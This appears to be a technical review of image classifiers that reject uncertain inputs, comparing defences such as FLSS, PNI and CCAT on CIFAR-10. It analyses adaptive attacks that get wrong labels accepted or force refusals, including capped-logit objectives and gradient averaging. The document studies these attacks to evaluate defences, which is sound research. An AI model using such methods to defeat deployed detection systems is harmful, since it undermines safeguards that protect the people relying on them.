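For PNI, Addepalli and colleagues say only that they used the model's randomness to find the threshold. They do not give the threshold or the number of runs. They also report no result for PNI without rejection, so the table does not show whether rejection improved its performance.

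The gap between FLSS and PNI is weak evidence about whether noise works better in features or in weights, because FLSS also trains with AWP. AWP alone reached 63.38% with no noise at test time.

### Why votes did worse than softmax confidence

Adversarial training scored 59.40% with softmax confidence and 51.63% with votes under input noise. FC was similar in the two cases, but FW rose from 30.09% to 39.23%, so the votes did worse mainly because they let more wrong answers through. The same happened with TRADES. The comparison isn't perfect, because the clean accuracies without noise also differ (83.80% and 84.37% for adversarial training), which suggests that each pair consists of two separately trained networks.

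A simple model helps to explain the result. Suppose that only two classes compete, that the predicted class leads by *d* when there is no noise, and that the noise gives this lead a standard deviation of *s*. The long-run vote share is then

$$v = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right).$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the lead, *d*. If *s* is the same for every image, softmax confidence and the vote count rank the images in the same order, except for the sampling error from counting only 100 votes. The vote count can improve on softmax confidence only if *s* tends to be larger relative to *d* when the answer is wrong. If *s* varies for unrelated reasons, the vote count does worse than softmax confidence.

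Earlier researchers hoped for such a difference because, according to the hypothesis Samavatian and colleagues describe, adversarial images lie in small pockets of the input space, so a little noise should move them out. But the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size, even uniform noise of up to 32/255 typically shifts the result by only about 4% as much as a tailored change of 8/255. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to tailored changes, so the gap between the two effects should be smaller in practice.

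FLSS is more likely to make *s* informative because it computes the spread separately for each image and trains for agreement between noisy runs on clean images. PNI's training has no such term, and nothing in its classification loss rewards disagreement on the images that the network gets wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agreement penalty on clean images worsened FLSS's result by only 2.3 points, and the corresponding penalty on attacked images also helped, even though it should make wrong answers more stable.

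Ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones matters even without noise. The three softmax rows for adversarial training, TRADES and AWP have almost the same FC, between 44.0% and 44.2%, so they differ almost entirely in how many wrong answers they accept. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found a related problem in a broader comparison of adversarial training methods. Several methods raised robust accuracy but became worse at giving wrong answers high uncertainty scores, so confident mistakes got past the threshold. A defence that does better in an ordinary robustness test can therefore do worse when it is allowed to reject inputs.

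Besides its poor score, PNI has an FC of only 25.31%, which is 18.7 points below that of adversarial training with softmax confidence. To match that method's score of 59.40% at this FC, PNI would have to cut its FW from 47.67% to 17.3%, which is lower than the FW of FLSS.

### Why CCAT scored zero

CCAT has the lowest FW in the table, 1.85%, but its robust accuracy on accepted inputs is zero. Its training lowers its confidence on attacked images, so it rejected every image under at least one of the five attacks. That left no image accepted and correctly classified under all five, so FC was 0% and the ratio is zero regardless of FW.

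The measure therefore scores a system that refuses nearly every attacked image like one that always accepts a wrong label. It suits systems that must keep answering under attack, as Addepalli and colleagues wanted for applications such as self-driving cars. FW would be more useful for a system that can safely hand any doubtful image to a person.

Even so, CCAT's low FW depends on the attack. Under an attack that Stutz and colleagues proposed, designed to give the wrong class a large lead, CCAT accepted up to 36.5% of images with a wrong label at its usual 1% clean-rejection limit. This worst case came at a change of only 3/255. At a 10% limit, the figure was 28.56%, while the worst case for FLSS was 25.73%, at 8/255.

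Addepalli and colleagues also combined the two defences. If CCAT accepts an image, FLSS labels it without noise and cannot reject it. If CCAT rejects the image, FLSS applies its own rejection threshold. The combination rejects at most about 1% of the clean images that it would have labelled correctly. However, FLSS can no longer reject an attacked image that CCAT accepts, and under the same attack FW rose from 25.73% for FLSS alone to 30.47% for the combination.

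### PNI probably had a much smaller network

Addepalli and colleagues state in the main text that all their experiments used ResNet-18. In the supplement, they list ResNet-18 for FLSS, AWP, TRADES and adversarial training, and ResNet-20 for CCAT because they used a pre-trained network. They do not name PNI's architecture there.

The clean accuracy listed for PNI is 85.48%, exactly what Rakin and colleagues reported for PNI-W on ResNet-20 with the noise off. A noise-off figure is appropriate because the column gives accuracy without sampling, but a separately trained ResNet-18 would be unlikely to match it to the second decimal place. ResNet-20 is also the example network in the code that He and colleagues released. Addepalli and colleagues most likely tested a ResNet-20, although they may instead have copied the clean accuracy from the PNI paper and run the attacks on a different network.

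ResNet-18 has about 41 times as many parameters as ResNet-20, despite the similar names. After plain adversarial training, Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-20 had 39.14% accuracy under 7 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the FLSS study, which used a different training recipe with early stopping and better-tuned settings, had 49.07% accuracy under a set of six much stronger attacks. If PNI was run on ResNet-20 with its original recipe, its accuracy under attack was at least ten points lower before noise or rejection was added. That would explain a good share of the difference in FC, but probably not all of it.

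### Counting the worst of several attacks

FC requires the classifier to succeed under every attack, while a single failure is enough for FW. Like repeated restarts of a single attack, this penalises a random classifier, which can fail by chance each time.

Suppose the system runs each image 100 times and accepts a label that gets at least 60 votes. If the correct label of an image has a long-run share of 62% of the votes, the system accepts the image about 70% of the time. If five attacks on that image all have no effect, and the system draws new noise for each, the chance that it accepts the image all five times is still only about one in six. An image with a long-run share of 80% almost always passes, so this problem is confined to images near the threshold.

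Addepalli and colleagues point out that even a clean image will probably be rejected eventually if the system evaluates it often enough, so they used a fixed set of noise vectors whenever they ran several attacks on one image. But they describe those vectors as draws for the feature layer of FLSS, and do not say whether they also fixed PNI's weight noise.

The published figures suggest that chance may have played a part. Every image belongs to FC, FW or the rejected group, and only the last two can overlap, so the size of the overlap is

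$$FC + FW + MPR - 100\%.$$

For PNI this is 37.77%, which means that 79% of the images it accepted with a wrong label under one attack were rejected under another. The share was 59% to 67% for the other four baselines that used votes, 40% to 51% for the three adversarially trained networks with softmax confidence, and 42% for FLSS. We would expect this pattern if PNI's decisions varied by chance, but attacks that differ widely in strength could also produce it.

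The choice of threshold matters less. Addepalli and colleagues set each threshold on the test images so that all defences had the same rejection rate, and they note that a deployed system would use held-out images. With about 8,500 correctly classified images, the rejection rate on new images would typically differ by only about a third of a percentage point, which is too small to explain a gap of 25 points.

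### Stronger attacks, without PNI

The study's main results use a different set of six attacks, which keeps PGD and both versions of APGD but replaces FAB and the Square attack with three attacks that try to give a wrong class a large lead. Addepalli and colleagues found such attacks much better at exposing weaknesses when a system can refuse to classify an input. They ran these attacks only on FLSS and the four baselines that looked strongest, so PNI has no result against them.

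| Defence | Robust accuracy on accepted inputs, five attacks | The same, six attacks | FW, five attacks | FW, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 59.40% | 51.15% | 30.09% | 42.00% |
| TRADES | 62.10% | 51.85% | 26.94% | 40.97% |
| AWP | 63.38% | 53.01% | 25.45% | 39.05% |
| FLSS | 72.40% | 56.16% | 19.46% | 33.69% |
| CCAT | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.85% | 8.52% |
| PNI-W | 34.69% | Not tested | 47.67% | Not tested |

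FLSS's lead over AWP shrank from 9.0 points to 3.2. FC hardly changed for the three adversarially trained baselines, so nearly all of their drop came from wrong answers that the first five attacks had failed to get accepted. For FLSS, FC fell from 51.10% to 43.16%. The results from the first five attacks had therefore overstated FLSS's performance more than that of the baselines, although the two FLSS rows have slightly different clean accuracies (80.22% and 80.51%) and may not come from the same network.

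PNI's 34.69% is best read as an upper limit for the same reason. A stronger attack could lower it by making PNI accept and mislabel some of the 27% of images that it rejected but never accepted with a wrong label. If the attack succeeded on all of them, the result would fall to 25.31%, even if it broke none of the images in FC.

Under the six attacks, rejection itself brought little benefit. For adversarial training, accuracy rose from 49.07% on all images to 51.15% on accepted ones. On CIFAR-100, TRADES's accuracy fell slightly, from 24.33% to 23.84%, because the threshold rejected some correctly classified images and the attacks got most misclassified ones accepted.

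Addepalli and colleagues also attacked FLSS with gradients averaged over up to 100 noise draws per step (EOT), and its accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 54.00% to 54.60% without rejection and from 65.65% to 67.12% on accepted inputs, which they take as a sign that the ordinary gradients were already reliable. They say the baselines do not need this test because only defences with randomness do. The networks with softmax confidence have no randomness, but PNI does. Popovic and colleagues found that averaging removed PNI's whole advantage on ImageNet, so PNI's result in the FLSS study may also be too high for this reason.

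### Doubling the noise, and attacks made for FLSS

Switching from ordinary noise and softmax confidence to doubled noise and rejection by votes raised the FLSS figure from 54.06% to 56.16%. FC rose from 42.28% to 43.16%, and FW fell from 35.84% to 33.69%. MPR rose from 42.18% to 47.42%, so an attacker could get more images rejected.

On CIFAR-100, the same two changes raised robust accuracy on accepted inputs from 28.79% to 29.95%. FC fell from 23.51% to 22.01%, and accuracy improved only because FW fell by more. MPR rose by nine points to 65.61%. Addepalli and colleagues do not report testing PNI with its noise multiplied in this way.

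They also designed ten attacks specifically for FLSS and tested them on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Six of these were aimed at a wrong label. The most effective attack altered an image until its noisy features resembled those of an image from another class, which left FLSS with 69.71% accuracy on accepted inputs. Another version was also meant to shrink the spread of the noise so that all the runs would agree on the wrong label, but it was slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 70.57%. The six standard attacks together were much stronger and reduced accuracy to 55.39%.

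The other four attacks were designed to make FLSS reject images. The most effective one made the class probabilities as even as possible and led FLSS to reject 50.8% of the images, compared with 49.5% for the standard attacks. On CIFAR-100, it raised MPR from 65.61% to 72.28%. PNI was not tested against any attack designed for its noise or its rejection rule.

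## Attacks that must fool the classifier and also be accepted

When a system can refuse to answer, an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to meet two conditions with one altered image. A wrong class must get the most votes, and its share of the votes must be above the threshold. If *c* is the wrong class, *t* is the threshold as a share of the votes and η is a draw of the noise, the attacker needs a change δ within the perturbation limit such that

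$$P_\eta\big(\text{the network with noise } \eta \text{ labels } x+\delta \text{ as } c\big) > t.$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete and uses everything known about the defence. Here that includes the threshold and the noise distribution, but not the individual noise draws.

### Crossing the refusal zone

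In the earlier two-class model, the vote share depends on the lead relative to *s*, the lead's standard deviation under the noise. With a threshold of 60%, the system refuses any image where the lead is at most about 0.25*s*. These images form a strip along the boundary between the two labels.

An attack that stops at the first misclassification ends just past the boundary, in the middle of this strip, so the system refuses the image. A tester might credit the defence for the refusal, although the attack stopped too early. If it continues until the wrong class leads by slightly more than 0.25*s*, the system accepts the wrong label. At a lead of *s*, the wrong class has 84% of the votes. Addepalli and colleagues suggest a similar reason why attacks that widen the wrong class's lead were much better at testing systems that can refuse.

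The vote count is hard to attack directly, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every vote as it was, so the count has no useful gradient. The lead in the logits does have one. Let *m*_η(δ) be the logit of class *c* minus the highest other logit under draw η. The attacker can maximise its average, with a cap κ on what any one draw contributes:

$$J(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\min\big(m_\eta(\delta),\,\kappa\big)\big].$$

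As in EOT, the attacker estimates the average *J* from many draws. Each draw contributes at most κ if class *c* wins it and at most 0 if *c* loses, so *c*'s vote share is at least *J*/κ. Raising *J* to 0.6κ therefore guarantees *c* at least 60% of the votes.

Without the cap, the average can be misleading. If class *c* leads by 10 in 40 of 100 draws and trails by 1 in the other 60, its average lead is 3.4, even though it gets only 40 votes. Capping each lead at 1 lowers the average to −0.2, and the attack can then raise it only by improving the result in the 60 draws that class *c* loses.

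In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call this a problem of consistency. If a higher value of the objective doesn't always mean a stronger attack, even a perfect optimiser may fail to break the defence. They found this flaw in many of the tests that designers had run on their own defences.

A wider lead usually requires a larger change to the image. *Attack as Defense* (2021) tests a detector that measures how robust an image's label is to further attack, and reports that high-confidence adversarial images can get past it but are much more distorted. Under a fixed perturbation limit, an attack may move some images into the strip but not across it, and refusal protects the system from these images.

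### Three noise-based detectors that failed

Feinman and colleagues proposed running a network many times with dropout, which switches off random activations, and refusing images on which the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector along with nine others. If *F*_r(*x*) is the list of class probabilities from run *r*, the uncertainty over *L* runs is

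$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2,$$

which adds up the variances of the class probabilities. They used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02. If every run is fully confident, one dissenting run out of 30 gives a *U* of 0.064, so the rule can refuse an image over a single vote.

On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the detector had a false-alarm rate below 1% and caught 75% of adversarial images made by an attacker who ignored it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of such images. Carlini and Wagner then added *U* to the attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60%. They traced the attack's failure to the use of probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude and make gradient descent work poorly.

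Their next attack left *U* out. It fixed a set of dropout draws and summed the capped logit losses over them, which is another form of the objective *J*. Once the wrong class wins nearly every draw, the runs agree, so *U* falls even though the attack doesn't target it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its success rate isn't measured at a fixed perturbation limit. On MNIST the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 without the defence to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose fivefold to 1.1 but remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for further work.

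The "odds are odd" test, which Roth and colleagues published in 2019, adds noise to the input and measures how the logits change. It assumes that adversarial images are more sensitive to noise than natural ones. Addepalli and colleagues point out that it also assumes an adversarial image either has an unusually confident wrong label or lies unusually close to a boundary. An attacker can avoid both conditions by matching features, altering the image until the values in an inner layer resemble those of a natural image from another class. The altered image should then respond to noise much as the natural one does.

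Also in 2019, Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that combines two opposing checks. Random noise should leave the label unchanged, but a few deliberate gradient steps should be able to change it. An input whose top class leads the others by a very wide margin passes the noise check but may fail the gradient check.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented both detectors in a study of thirteen published defences. For each detector, they had to choose a better objective and ensure it was consistent. The designers of nearly all thirteen defences had already run their own adaptive attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen, all but one team acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

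PNI's vote threshold is easier to target than either of these tests in one respect, because the system never rejects an image for having too many votes. The attacker therefore does not need to imitate a natural image's response to noise.

### Making the system refuse

Some attackers gain from making the classifier reject an input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. To force a rejection, the attacker only has to lower every class's score to the threshold or below.

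If the threshold *t* is at least half the votes, forcing a refusal is never harder than getting a wrong answer accepted. Suppose the system labels a clean image correctly, and some change would make it accept a wrong label. As the attacker applies that change gradually, the correct class's long-run vote share falls from above *t* to below 1 − *t*, so at some point it equals *t*. No other class can then have more than 1 − *t*, which is at most *t*, so the system refuses after a smaller change than the wrong label needs. A lower threshold, such as the 33 votes out of 100 in FLSS, doesn't guarantee this, because the image may pass directly from one accepted label to another.

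The clean-rejection rate measures how many correctly classified images are already in the refusal strip. The number of refusals an attacker can force depends on how many more images are close enough to be pushed into it, which the procedure for setting the threshold doesn't take into account. This is why PNI could have an MPR of 65% at a 10% clean-rejection rate.

Even a very low clean-rejection rate does not prevent small changes to an image from causing refusals. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST, where it rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, a twentieth of the perturbation limit of 0.4, caused a refusal. CCAT still scored 75.5% on a common measure of robust accuracy that counts every refusal of an altered image as a success.

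### Charging more for refusing small changes

Chen and colleagues propose to score a refusal by how much the attacker changed the image. Refusing a clean image costs as much as a wrong answer, and the cost falls, or at least does not rise, as the change grows. Their step version charges the full cost for changes up to a chosen share of the limit and nothing beyond it. Their ramp version charges

$$\ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k}$$

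for refusing a change of size *r*, where *k* sets how quickly the cost falls. The total robust loss then assumes that the attacker causes whichever costs more on each image, a wrong answer or a refusal.

Since the right penalty for a refusal depends on the application, they recommend reporting a whole curve, *R*(*a*). This is the error rate when a refusal counts as an error only if the image was changed by at most a fraction *a* of the limit. At *a* = 0, refusals count only for clean images, and by *a* = 1 they all count, as in ordinary robust accuracy. With the linear ramp (*k* = 1), the total robust loss is the average height of the curve.

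They also analyse a two-class system that refuses every image within a distance *b* of the boundary. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker limited to changes of size ε has to reach the boundary and then go a further *b*, so this works only on images within ε − *b* of the boundary. Forcing a refusal with a change of at most *a*ε works on images within *a*ε + *b* of the boundary. The table applies these results to ε = 8/255, with refusals counted as errors for changes up to 2/255. It gives all distances in units of 1/255.

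| Strip on each side of the boundary | A wrong answer is possible within | A costly refusal is possible within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |

A strip of 3 is best here because the system then fails only on images within 5 of the boundary, compared with 8 if it can't refuse. If every refusal counts as an error, any strip makes the guarantee worse.

A vote share is an imperfect way to define such a strip of rejected inputs, because it measures distance to the boundary in units of the noise. Where the noise changes the output a lot, the strip is wide and small changes to the input cause rejections. Chen and colleagues instead trained a classifier that rejects inputs based on how consistent its predictions are. On CIFAR-10, it reduced total robust loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, for several choices of penalty and under strong adaptive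 attacks.

### Combining two rejection scores

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the true class. No deployed system can compute this score. If a system first rejects every image whose predicted class has a probability of one half or less, true confidence on the remaining images is above one half exactly when the prediction is right, because two classes can't both have more than half. Rejecting the images with true confidence below one half would then remove every error.

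Without the true label, the system has to estimate this score. Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to output a factor *A* between 0 and 1, and multiply the ordinary confidence by it. The ideal factor is the true class's probability divided by the predicted class's. If the classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the ideal factor is 0.125 if the image shows a dog and 1 if it shows a cat.

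The factor does not need to be exact. Pang and colleagues prove that if *A* is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, the two scores still separate right from wrong predictions among images whose confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ). With ξ = 0.5, that means a confidence above 67%. In the example, an estimate of 0.375 for the dog gives a score of 0.30, and an estimate of 0.75 for the cat gives 0.60, so a threshold of one half still works.

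The weakness is that the extra network must also be accurate on attacked images, and the system can't check the network's error without the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet the theorem's conditions, for example about half of the adversarial inputs in one test.

Their measurements show how much accuracy is lost by estimating the score. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, allowing it to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. With 10 steps of PGD, accuracy on accepted images was 57.2% using ordinary confidence and 88.8% using true confidence. In a separate test with 100 steps, the learned score alone raised accuracy only from 57.3% to 58.2%.

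Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the learned score together, and report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In one test, the smallest successful change had a Euclidean length of 0.87 when the attack had to fool only the classifier, and 3.28 when it had to fool both. But this attack had to reach a score above the median for the training images. A threshold that rejects 5% of correct inputs would accept much lower scores, so an attacker who knew that threshold would probably need a smaller change.

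The same design could combine PNI's vote share with its mean class probability, but the two thresholds' combined rejections would have to stay within the clean-rejection limit. If each threshold rejected 10% of correct clean predictions, together they could reject up to 20%.

### The classifier hidden in a detector

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that withstands changes up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. The detector counts as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the right label and never accepts a wrong label within ε. The new classifier works as follows:

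1. Run the detector on the input, which may be an attacked image, and return its label if it accepts.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the input for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

Suppose the attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The detector accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the input, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector gives it the right label. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust.

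This classifier is impractical because nobody knows an efficient way to search for an accepted image, or to prove that none exists, when the detector is a deep network. Good detection could therefore be feasible in principle even if good classification is not. Tramèr doubts that extra computation explains the difference, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and seems to be limited mainly by a lack of data. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector.

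Conversely, a similar search turns a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 into a detector that withstands changes of size ε, if the system refuses any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. The refused inputs form the refusal strip again, here ε/2 wide. Leaving computation aside, the option to refuse therefore helps, but it at most doubles the size of the change that a system can withstand.

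A reader can use this result to check a detector's claimed robust accuracy against that of the best known classifier at half the perturbation limit. In 2021, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would have implied a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, where the best one trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

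A detector that doesn't work can still pass the check. Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented the "odds are odd" test, yet it passed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its published figures implied a robust accuracy of at least 66%, which is below the 79% benchmark. PNI passes too, because the wrong answers it accepted in the FLSS study limit its robust accuracy with detection to about 52%.

Tramèr suggests looking for a similar result for defences that use randomness at test time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two-class problems, showing that for every randomised classifier there is a fixed one that matches it.

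### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's chosen class. The verifier trains on attacked images that fool the classifier and are also designed to fool the verifier.

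An extra term in the training attack makes the classifier's internal activations resemble an "activation signature", a pattern typical of genuine images of the target class. The system does not need the signatures after training.

Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that the system refuses the 5% of clean calibration images with the least support from the verifier. The calibration images include ones that the classifier got wrong, which the rule used with PNI excludes. Across three datasets, the system refused between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean test images.

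Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the classifier and the verifier together. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier were also accepted. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object. The first three attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the last could change the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 3.0.

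| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in training | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, refined with PGD | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, Euclidean limit | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Four simpler detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of images from PGD attacks aimed at their own scores. Most of the improvement comes from training on attacks against the verifier. In one comparison, removing this training raised the acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%. The acceptance rate under PGD was lower without the signatures, at 51.1%, but the signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

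These attacks fooled the classifier nearly every time, so an acceptance rate of 57% means the attacker got a wrong answer accepted on more than half of the images. In the FLSS study, plain adversarial training with a softmax threshold accepted wrong answers on 42% of images, although its clean-rejection limit was looser. The attacker facing the verifier also had to produce a preassigned wrong class for each image. An attacker free to choose the easiest wrong class would probably do better.

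Tramèr's reduction makes the poor result under the Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10 less surprising. The best classifier in his comparison had only 30% robust accuracy at a Euclidean limit of 1.45, so a detector that did much better at 3.0 would have implied a major advance in classification. The higher detection rate on STL-10 may be due to its larger images, which spread a change of the same length over more pixels.
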